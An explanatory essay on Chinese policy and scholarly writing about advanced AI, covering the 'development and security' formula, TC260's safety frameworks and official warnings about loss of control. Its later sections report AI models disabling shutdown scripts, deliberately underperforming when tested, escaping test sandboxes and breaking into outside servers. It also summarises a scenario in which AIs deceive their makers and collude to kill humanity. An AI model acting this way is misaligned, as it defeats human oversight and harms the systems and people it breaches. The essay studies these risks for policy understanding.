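# How Chinese-language writing imagines the future of advanced AI

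## Who writes about the future of AI in China, and for whom?

Chinese-language writing on the future of advanced artificial intelligence includes government plans, technical standards, think-tank reports, corporate white papers, WeChat articles and novels. Most of it never appears in English, though Chinese agencies translate a few texts and foreign institutes translate some more. The authors want different things from their readers. For example, a planner in Beijing wants provincial officials to spend money in a certain way, while a novelist wants to sell books. It therefore helps to know who wrote a text, and what that author has the power to make happen, before asking what it predicts about 2035 or about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks).

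### The authors and their readers

The Communist Party's leaders and the State Council, China's cabinet, write mainly for officials. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the State Council sits one step below the Party's Politburo and coordinates 26 ministries and 31 provincial governments. Its August 2025 policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, is a central text and aims to spread AI through nearly every industry and part of society by 2035. The policy even mentions methods in philosophical research, apparently because so many departments contributed. President Xi Jinping sets the direction in general terms, but *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) found none of the usual signs that he had dictated the details of AI rules, and traced many provisions to scholars and think tanks.

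The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, guides a cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. For the newest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 brought together research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is mostly a catalogue of risks and countermeasures, but its preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether AI's development will outrun their foresight and control.

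Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, think the Framework's main audience is domestic, although its English version might suggest that the CAC wants to impress foreigners. They point out that the CAC launched the 2025 edition at China's Cybersecurity Week rather than waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and that the first edition had already led to Chinese standards. TC260 launched the 2026 edition at Cybersecurity Week too.

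The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, publishes white papers and blue books for companies. These reports describe a field, forecast its trends and recommend action. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, says in its preface that industry urgently needs a systematic framework for action, and offers one. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which elect the country's senior researchers as members, advise the government on technology over much longer periods. Their natural readers are the planners who divide up research money.

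University think tanks write for officials and other scholars, and their writing is the most speculative. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, by 杨, 陈 and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai, examines the risks and ethics of an age of superintelligence. Their advisers include scholars from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and a member of the state institute for electronics standards. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argues that senior academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States because they staff the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese executives are less willing and less free to debate in public. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has warned in print of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, has also lectured the Politburo on AI.

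Companies publish anyway, often with government bodies. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025) records that China Telecom, Huawei and Ant Group published a white paper on AI agents with a research institute of the police ministry. Regulators sometimes write a company's wording into law. Their 2022 rules use "deep synthesis", a bland term that Tencent had promoted in place of "deepfakes".

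Technology media such as AI Era and Synced reach engineers, investors and interested laypeople, often through WeChat. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* suggests that contributors to these outlets may also influence policymakers and staff at the leading AI companies, though it is hard to know how much. Scientists reach a similar public through speeches. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that many of these speeches are given to purely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, and cites this as evidence against the suspicion that Chinese warnings about AI are a performance for foreigners. Novelists have the widest readership but no official standing.

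Sheehan describes the links between these groups as a funnel. An event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a problem, and Party ideology determines what kind of problem it is. Scholars, journalists and companies argue over solutions, and then ministries write the rule. Ideas also move in the opposite direction. Much of what the scholars, journalists and companies write makes more sense as an attempt to reach officials in the ministries.

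### How much weight a text carries

According to Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese elite politics, the higher the rank of whoever issues an official comment, the more authority it has. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) applies her rule to newspapers, and it works for writing about AI too. Legal force is a separate matter. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* sorts Chinese law into four levels: the constitution, laws, national regulations, and local and ministry rules. Party decisions and government plans aren't among these levels, but officials still obey them.

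| Kind of text | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | The July 2024 plenum's call for an AI safety oversight system | Sets the direction for every official; few details |
| State Council plan or "Opinions" | The State Council's "AI Plus" policy | Officials must carry it out |
| Law, regulation or ministry rule | The 2022 rules on synthetic media | Legally binding on companies |
| Mandatory national standard | A planned standard for AI agents | Binding once in force |
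| Framework or guideline | TC260's Framework 3.0 | Voluntary; feeds later standards |
| Institute, university or company report | CAICT's 2026 report | None; may supply ideas |
| Essay, media article or novel | A scientist's speech | None |

Texts from the top leadership tend to contain the least about the future. In the 2024 plenum decision, the Party leadership gave AI safety a single clause, and Sheehan had to work out its meaning from the clauses around it. Similarly, the Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* notes that outsiders cannot tell what the Party means by its goal of "world-class forces" by mid-century, and that senior officials may not have decided. Detailed Chinese pictures of 2049 come only from authors who have no power to put them into effect.

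Document titles add to the confusion. In Chinese administration, "opinions" are a formal type of document, though the word sounds optional in English. The rules of one university, 河南师范大学 (Henan Normal University), which follow the national regulation of 2012, define an opinion as a text that gives views on an important question and ways of handling it. A State Council opinion works as an instruction, even though opinions are not among the kinds of legislation listed in Article 2 of China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). Official targets can also prompt a great deal of construction. According to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, local governments raced to build data centres to meet theirs, often with little regard for demand or the local power grid.

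The TC260 Framework is the hardest case because it matters even though it isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, explained in an interview on 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it is guidance regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. It also gives early notice of firmer rules. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and ten days after the second edition, it began recruiting drafters for a standard on grading risks. By July 2026, the national standards authority had ordered work on a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's weekly industry digest, *网信产业动态周报* (2026).

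The same digest includes a government promise to speed up work on an AI Law. China did not have one that summer, but two scholars' drafts with that title had been available in English for some time. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) labels its translation an "unofficial scholars' draft". The introduction to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* describes the other text as a preliminary draft of China's proposed law that has circulated among legal scholars, which a hurried reader could easily take to mean a government bill. Scholars' drafts sometimes shape a Chinese law, but sometimes the whole legislative effort stalls.

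Many of these mistakes come from haste. After Donald Trump's phone call with Taiwan's president in 2016, a Guardian headline said "state media" were urging China to plan to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in the Global Times, a commercial tabloid under the Party's main newspaper, and Miller denies that anything in it is authoritative. Authoritative statements take hours or days to appear, so reporters on deadline use what they have. The error is also easy to make because the state owns the press, and official outlets themselves blur differences in authority. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), for example, attributes Framework 3.0 only to "the Chinese government".

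It is also a mistake to dismiss all unofficial writing. The Asan Forum argues that such writing can help readers interpret official policy and see which questions the leadership has left open, but warns that well-informed experts are hard to tell from merely prolific ones.

### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, the prevention of accidents, and security, the defence against threats, including political ones. In 2018 Xi told officials to 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控. This can be correctly translated as "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable", which suggests engineers testing a system before release, or with "secure" in place of "safe", which suggests a state trying to keep the technology from foreign powers and domestic opponents. Sheehan judged from context that Chinese leaders using the phrase had for years meant something close to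 "secure".

Official English does not settle whether 安全 means "safety" or "security". The cover of Framework 3.0 translates it as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. China Daily (2024) called the first edition a framework on AI "security". A 2025 industry pledge, printed in both languages in IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), translates the word as "Security and Safety".

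The ambiguity has led foreign analysts to disagree. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Western researchers hear a consensus on catastrophic risk where Chinese officials mean political control. Its evidence is a set of CAC standards that name 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. This is strong evidence about those standards, but not about every use of the word. In the 2024 plenum decision, the Party leadership put AI *anquan* beside food, drug and biological safety and dealt with online content in a separate section, so Sheehan reads it there as protection against large-scale public dangers. Sheehan and Singer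 also accept that political content has driven China's binding AI rules. The accident sense of *anquan* has so far appeared mostly in high-level statements and voluntary frameworks.

### Foresight, forecast and scenario

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures, usually to guide policy or investment. For example, an academy might ask three hundred engineers which care robots an ageing country will need by 2050. A forecast is a claim that events can prove wrong, such as "half of China's nursing homes will use care robots by 2035". A scenario is a connected story with actors and dates, such as one in which a Shenzhen company halves the price of its robots in 2031, nursing homes in Henan dismiss their night staff, and a faulty update the following winter leaves the residents alone. A scenario need not be the future its writers think most likely, so readers cannot score it as they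 would a forecast.

### The American race narrative and *AI 2027*

In the race narrative, the United States and China compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence first, and the winner gains lasting dominance. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work people do, though the Chinese term can also mean just "general-purpose AI". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear of losing back to 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

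*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, turns the narrative into a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that speeds up its own research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has far fewer chips and trails by about six months. China's leader pools the country's AI research around DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model Agent-2. OpenBrain races on until its staff find evidence that a later model, Agent-4, is working against them. The scenario then has two endings. In one, the Americans keep going for fear of losing their lead, the American and Chinese AIs strike a bargain with each other, and in 2030 they wipe out humanity. In the other, the Americans slow down, replace Agent-4 with models whose reasoning people can check, and still finish ahead. They reach a settlement with China, and a small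 American committee ends up in control of superintelligence. Manuel shared the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Chinese outlets retold it. AI Frontiers found that at least one of these retellings didn't mention China.

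## What does the phrase "development and security" do to official visions of AI?

Official Chinese documents rarely contain stories like *AI 2027*. They describe the future through a formula, 发展和安全 ("development and security"), which holds that the country must pursue both together. Officials use it to justify both subsidies for AI and rules that restrain it. Its wording has changed since 2014, and the changes give some idea of which goal takes priority when the two conflict.

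### From national security doctrine to AI policy

In *习近平安全观及其时代价值*, Sun Yeqing of the Shanghai Party School dates Xi's "holistic" concept of national security to 15 April 2014, when Xi presented it to the new Central National Security Commission. A month later, in *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation* (2014), Xi told Asian leaders that security covers cyberspace, energy and natural disasters as well as armies. He called development the foundation of security, and security the precondition for development. He then went further, saying that for most Asian countries "development means the greatest security".

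Xi argued that peace doesn't last in poor countries and that war destroys growth. The same idea is awkward when applied to AI, because if development is itself the greatest security, the two can hardly conflict and a government never has to trade one for the other. The State Council came close to this view in the opening of its *New Generation AI Development Plan* (2017), where the danger is falling behind. It observed that the leading developed countries treat AI as a way to protect national security, and it wanted China to seize a strategic opportunity and build a first-mover advantage (先发优势).

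By 2023 the wording had changed. The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* asked all countries to follow the principle of 发展和安全并重, or equal emphasis on development and security. This treats the two as separate goods, so it at least allows for a trade-off. The Initiative also calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. However, its language about development is partly a complaint about American export controls. It states that every country, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop AI, and that nobody should maliciously cut the global supply chain. Some of the text is therefore about who can buy chips, which a foreign reader might miss if they took the phrase to be about balancing speed against caution.

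TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, then added a ranking. The first principle of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is equal emphasis on development and security, the second is to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and the third makes preventing risks the "starting point and ultimate goal". The 2026 edition combines all three in one long Chinese sentence, which gives development and security equal weight and then calls innovation the 第一要务, or first task. The 2026 sentence therefore repeats a priority on growth that TC260 had already set in 2024.

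The sentence is still odd, because a committee writing about safety has named innovation as the first task of safety governance. The wording is defensible if "first task" means what officials do first and "starting point and ultimate goal" means why they do it. But "first task" is more useful guidance for an official who must choose between launching a product and delaying it.

Between 2024 and 2026, TC260 strengthened its provisions on both development and security. In the first edition, it promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The third edition adds risks to human survival and development, and its opening principle includes work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks. It also offers companies regulatory "sandboxes", where they can try new products under supervision and are allowed to make and correct mistakes. TC260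 describes good governance as running alongside the technology (随行伴跑).

### Two documents in the summer of 2025

In July 2025, the Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan for an international audience. Its opening, in Sinocism's (2025) translation, pairs "unprecedented opportunities for development" with "unprecedented risks and challenges" and presents global cooperation as the only way to handle both.

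In its "AI Plus" opinions, issued a month later, the State Council called for the adoption rate of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It wants China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society" by 2035. Geopolitechs' *China Releases AI Plus Policy* takes the first target to mean that AI assistants and AI "employees" will be as ordinary as mobile payments, and compares the pace with the spread of WeChat Pay and Alipay between 2015 and 2018.

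Security appears in the Chinese text of the overall requirements as 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), the last of five working methods, after forward planning, systematic deployment, policies for each sector, and openness. It has no percentage or date attached. Its place in the list is weak evidence, since Chinese officials may put an item last because it sounds right there. The missing number matters more, because without one there is no way to measure whether a provincial governor has fallen short on "controllable", as there is with the 70% target.

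### The Five-Year Plan

In March 2026, China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026–2030. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In it, the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier, Chinese science policymakers mostly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States.

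Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) examined all 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The previous plan treated AI mainly as frontier science, whereas the new one focuses on using it in industry and gives far more space to safety. The planners call for managing risk throughout an AI system's life, through monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which closely follows what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025. But the only risks they name are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. They mention jobs much more often, promising to monitor AI's effect on employment and to retrain workers.

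Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates a phrase in the draft plan as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", which some English-speaking readers took as a commitment to build AGI. Concordia AI considers this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023, but calls the framing deliberately cautious. "Exploring" sets no deadline, and the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous. The planners also want industry-specific models developed alongside general ones, which suggests that the government has not staked everything on reaching AGI first.

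### Xi's speech and the "four questions of the times"

On 17 July 2026, Xi gave his first keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026). He said that humanity had to face four questions of the times (时代之问):

- When machines begin to think, how should people live with them?
- When algorithms take part in decisions, how can we guarantee *anquan*?
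- When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
- When divides keep widening, how can everyone benefit?

The questions quickly entered official writing. Five days after the speech, the overseas edition of People's Daily (2026) printed an interview in which Zhu Konglin explained why the question of living with thinking machines comes first. Zhu argued that it is the root question because problems of safety, governance and fair access arise only once machines can think. Zhu's answer is a red line that AI must always serve people and never dominate them. Two months after the speech, TC260 listed finding "correct answers" to the questions as one purpose of its new Framework.

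All four questions take the form "when something happens, how should people respond?" None is about whether to build thinking machines. Later in his speech, Xi said in Chinese that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. Here too, he treated the speed as given and the safeguards as what must adjust. He also compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse of great endurance, which should run both fast and steadily.

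The official English translation makes the speech sound more cautious than the Chinese original. In Chinese, Xi said that China always gives development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重). In the English, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", and the reference to equal weight is missing. Someone who reads only the English would think that Xi had singled out safety for emphasis, when he had repeated the formula about development and security.

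He also asked other countries not to stretch the concept of national security in AI. This request is in tension with his own 2014 concept of national security, which covers threats from terrorism to natural disasters.

### What the formula permits and what it rules out

The phrase leaves room for a great deal of safety work, as long as advocates present that work as helping growth. CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, wrote in January 2026 that AI can develop sustainably only if a "safety core" (安全内核) sits inside the "development flywheel" (发展飞轮). Testing, risk grades, incident reporting and emergency drills are all compatible with this view. An official could probably also justify stopping a specific dangerous system, since TC260 allows timely measures against threats to human survival.

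A general pause is much harder to fit into "development and security", because it would suspend the "first task" and put the 90% target at risk. Chinese advocates of caution have therefore adapted their language. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) said the letter was not meant to impede AI and described it as a search for "steady and healthy development". This description is generous, since the letter's title begins with "Pause", but it allowed the essay to raise catastrophic risk without opposing development.

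Individuals can go further. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the headline "Better slow than sorry". A People's Daily commentator conducted the interview, which was prompted by another open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own. The formula therefore lets the case for slowing down appear in the state press, but as a personal opinion that no ministry has to answer.

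### The AI-45° Law

In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading Chinese research institute, graph a similar pairing, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. In their view, both should ideally improve at the same rate, so that AI moves up a 45-degree line. They allow some deviation, but argue that existing AI has fallen far below the line because developers add safety measures only after they find faults. They call the result "crippled AI", which is powerful but fragile.

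The dangerous region is at the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low. The "red lines" there come from a series of international meetings of scientists and cover autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. A "yellow line" gives early warning. Models below it need only basic tests, while more capable ones need much stricter checks.

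Suppose an examiner scores capability (C) and safety (S) from 0 to 100, so that a system's height above the graph's line is S − C. A program that only marks suspicious chest X-rays for a doctor might score 30 for capability and 60 for safety. It sits 30 points above the line, and its makers could add abilities without much worry. An agent that writes and runs code on a company's network might score 80 for capability and 35 for safety, which puts it 45 points below the line.

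Now suppose the agent's developer improves both scores by 10. Capability and safety have advanced at the same rate, as the law requires, but the scores are now 90 and 45, still 45 points apart. Equal progress moves a system parallel to the line, so the system can return to it only if safety improves faster than capability for a while or capability stops advancing. The graph therefore gives a reason for something very like a pause, which the phrase "equal emphasis" does not.

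It has a serious weakness, though, because capability and safety have no common unit. If the examiner made the safety test easier and the agent scored 75 instead of 35, the agent would move almost to the line even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Whoever writes the tests therefore decides where the line runs. Yang and colleagues accept that scientists still need to agree on the thresholds.

The laboratory has also tried to build a model that follows the law, described in *SafeWork-R1* (2025). It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It first strengthened the model's general abilities, then trained it for safety and capability together. The paper concludes that the two can improve side by side if the starting model is already strong. If that held for much more powerful systems, the conflict between development and security would largely disappear, but so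 far the result covers only one training method, which also put capability first.

### A real balance, or a formula that lets growth win?

Some Chinese scholars take the phrase at face value. In the Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, Yao Xu argues that Beijing has moved so quickly to regulate AI because it is committed to both innovation and security. Safety takes up a growing share of the Five-Year Plan and of TC260's frameworks, which supports this reading. So does an anecdote from Paul Triolo in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). At the Shanghai conference, he heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

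The sceptical reading starts from incentives. In the same collection, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. He also found that Chinese AI companies generally treat safety as obeying rules and give little priority to loss of control. His evidence is conversations at a conference, some of them with companies that want fewer American restrictions on chips, so it deserves some caution.

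Local plans are similar. Two weeks after Xi's speech, the city of Chongqing issued its own AI plan to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The plan repeats the 90% adoption target and sets a goal for the city's core AI industries to exceed 250 billion yuan. Its goal for safety governance is a "basically sound" (基本健全) system.

Both readings may be right about different kinds of *anquan*. A regional leader's career depends on four things, including social stability, so security can take priority when growth threatens political control, as the binding rules on content show. There is much less evidence that it also takes priority when the threat is an accident or a loss of control over AI.

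The formula is compatible with either policy, so further speeches won't settle the matter. A better test would be a case in which officials had to give something up for safety. For example, regulators might accept slower adoption and hold back a popular Chinese agent that produced no forbidden content but had evaded its operators' controls in testing. The planned mandatory standard for AI agents will be an early test. If most products already on sale pass without changes, the sceptics will have a good argument. It would also help to know whether any official has lost a promotion over an AI accident.

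The balance between development and security would be easier to measure in spending than in official wording. In March 2024, the former Baidu president Zhang Yaqin proposed that AI developers spend a tenth of their funds on studying risk, according to Yicai's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*. Equal emphasis would presumably require more than a tenth, but published accounts showing even that much would be stronger evidence of balance than anything in the official texts.

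## Do official documents take loss of control seriously?

Loss of control (失控) is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese regulators first explicitly described such a situation in September 2024, in the first edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The framework's three editions cover much of the same ground, so comparing them shows how official thinking has changed.

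### From a future risk to a present one

TC260 put loss of control last in the 2024 edition's list of risks, after discrimination and challenges to the "traditional social order". In a one-sentence entry headed "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", it warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The Chinese wording is slightly more cautious than the official English. Reuters translates it as a possibility that "could not be ruled out", while TC260's own translators wrote "there is a risk".

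The mention of self-awareness makes the entry sound like science fiction. It is also unnecessary, because a program can copy itself or resist being switched off without being aware of anything.

In 2025, TC260 revised its scenario so that AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it gathers resources and seeks power. It also added a fifth principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", to the previous year's four. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

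The 2025 edition also has an appendix on trustworthy AI, which starts with human control. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 wants people to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought the discussion of extreme risks was among the most important changes because it brought existential risk into policy. A one-click stop makes sense for a warehouse robot but would help much less in TC260's own scenario, where the AI may already have copied itself elsewhere.

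The best-known warning is in the preface to the 2026 edition, where TC260 describes a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势) in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, so that progress may speed itself up. In 2025 TC260 treated the leap as hypothetical, but it now writes that the trend has already appeared. In the preface, it asks only for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) in response.

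A less noticed passage later in the 2026 edition probably matters more. TC260 now lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" among the flaws of existing models, alongside made-up answers and malicious prompts. To complete a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script so that they could keep working, models that recognised they were being tested and deliberately did worse, and models that broke out of an isolated test environment to get a better score and then broke into real systems outside it. Several of these behaviours resemble those in the 2024 entry, except that they do not involve self-awareness.

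TC260 doesn't name any companies, but the break-in closely matches an incident in July 2026. The website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, described it in a commentary that month. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could exploit security flaws. It had relaxed their safeguards but cut off direct internet access. The models found a way online, identified the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as a possible source of material about the test, and broke into its servers. The commentator compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's office for the answers.

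Chinese models can behave this way too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox (a closed test environment) run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Weapons knowledge

TC260 warned in 2024 that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also told developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of their training material. The 2025 edition therefore did not introduce this risk, though it is often credited with doing so.

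TC260's additions in 2025 mostly explained how this might happen. TC260 warned that terrorists could get weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with military uses during training. But one of the remedies they quote is still to exclude sensitive data from training, which can't stop a model from looking up the same facts later.

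In the 2025 edition, "loss of control" can mean that an AI has escaped its operators, but it can also mean that dangerous people have obtained information. TC260 calls the second problem a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities".

The edition also covers open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. TC260 warned that criminals could use them to train "malicious models", and proposed stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and their criticism seems right, because assessing inherited flaws does not stop a criminal who wants a harmful model and has already downloaded the weights.

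### Three classes of risk

TC260 divided risks into two classes in 2024, and the 2026 edition has three:

- **Inherent risks** (内生) come from defects in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment.
- **Application risks** (应用) arise when people use AI, whether by mistake or with bad intentions.
- **Derivative risks** (衍生) are AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and include the possibility that AI escapes human control. The official English sometimes calls them "secondary".

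For example, a bank's chatbot might invent an interest rate, which is an inherent risk. A fraudster might use the same chatbot to write convincing emails to pensioners, which is an application risk. If the bank closes half its branches because customers prefer the chatbot, the effect on employment is a derivative risk.

Loss of control falls into more than one class of risk. A model that disables its shutdown script has an inherent flaw. TC260 treats an agent that launches a cyberattack to finish a legitimate task as an application risk, and AI leaving human control altogether as a derivative one. Separating these cases lets engineers test for the first two now, without first agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible. But all three could be stages of one accident, and because TC260 divides responsibility for safety among developers, service providers and users, each might deal with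 only their own part.

A risk's inclusion in the catalogue is also little evidence that it is a priority. TC260 puts the familiar complaint about foreign export controls in the same class of inherent risks as a model that resists being switched off.

### Grading an agent

TC260 introduced a grading system in 2025 to decide which risks need strict treatment. The first appendix of the 2026 edition sets out the system's principles. A grade depends on where people use the AI, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The countermeasures should match the grade. TC260 wants each industry's regulators to adapt the system, so a health regulator and a banking regulator could treat the same software differently.

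The second appendix is a risk-management framework for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software. It takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, three times as many as the grading principles. In the main text, TC260 groups the dangers of agents under permissions, planning, tool use, and memory. It also calls agents that get out of control a "prominent risk".

Suppose a company in Hangzhou sells an agent that orders medicines for 400 county hospitals. It reads stock records, predicts demand and places orders of up to 50,000 yuan without human approval. An examiner could grade it as follows, using "low", "medium" and "high" for simplicity.

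1. **Where people use it: high.** A mistake could leave a ward without insulin. The same agent ordering printer paper would be low.
2. **Intelligence: medium.** The agent plans its own steps and spends money, but it does only one narrow job.
3. **Scale: high.** All 400 hospitals share one system, so a faulty update could affect every one of them overnight.
4. **Countermeasures: strict.** With two highs and a medium, the agent belongs near the top of the range.

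The examiner would then go through the four groups of dangers. The agent's login should let it order medicines but not change patients' records. If its goal is never to run out of anything, it might hoard drugs that other hospitals need. A supplier's price list could contain false data or hidden instructions. The agent might also remember an emergency substitution from last winter and keep applying it as a rule.

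In May 2026, the cyberspace regulator and other bodies issued guidelines that address such problems. According to Reuters, they say developers should improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. In this case, the company would need to notice that insulin orders had tripled, pause the agent, cancel the orders and restore the earlier settings. The guidelines also say that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. The agent would lose most of its value if this means a pharmacist must approve each order, but the hospitals may already comply if a cancel button is enough.

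The company could lower its grade by starting in one hospital, with a pharmacist checking every order. This is a strength of the system because it rewards a cautious launch.

The grading system seems less well suited to the most advanced models. The unreleased OpenAI model that helped break into Hugging Face had no customers and was in a test, so an examiner could have graded it low for both use and scale. Strict controls would then apply only if a high level of intelligence were enough on its own to require them. For catastrophic risk, this rule is probably the most important detail for industry regulators to get right.

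### What worries the Ministry of State Security

TC260 released the 2026 edition on 14 September. The day before, Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service as minister of state security, had published an essay on AI with a different emphasis. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen listed six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the country's political regime. Reuters reports that Chen also wrote that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure.

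In Chen's example, the danger comes from a rival that has powerful AI firmly under its control. China would need better defences against that, and possibly better models of its own. If the danger were a system that nobody could control, whoever was building it would need to show restraint.

The essay appeared just after researchers at Anthropic had warned that AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction, and the company's chief executive had called for slower development. Beijing rejected the idea, and the Global Times called it a "Cold War" tactic. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing's fear of people using AI to tear society apart is more immediate than its fear of rogue agents. Her argument fits Chen's essay well, but it fits TC260's 2026 edition less well because that edition describes models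 that evade their operators without any malicious person involved.

### Qiushi and the "intelligence explosion"

Two months later, in mid-November 2026, the Party Central Committee's theoretical journal, Qiushi (求是, "Seeking Truth"), went further than either of them. It published a warning about an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), meaning very fast growth in AI ability caused by recursive self-improvement. AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the summary by jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

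The claim about goals is the most significant part because it describes an AI that itself pursues something people didn't want, which is close to what Western researchers call misalignment. Much Chinese official writing instead treats AI as dangerous because criminals misuse it or because it makes mistakes.

The article is probably *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, which is about the practical challenges of global AI governance. Qiushi's website directed readers to it later that month. The author signed it 青原 (Qing Yuan), which looks like a pen name. Official publications often use pen names for collective or institutional views, but a pen name alone doesn't show which office, if any, approved the text.

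Qiushi ranks far above a newspaper like the Global Times, so its editors would be unlikely to print a claim about human extinction carelessly. But an article in it isn't a Central Committee decision, and no ministry has to act on it. Publication there suggests that the idea is now acceptable at a high level of the Party, but doesn't establish that the leadership believes it.

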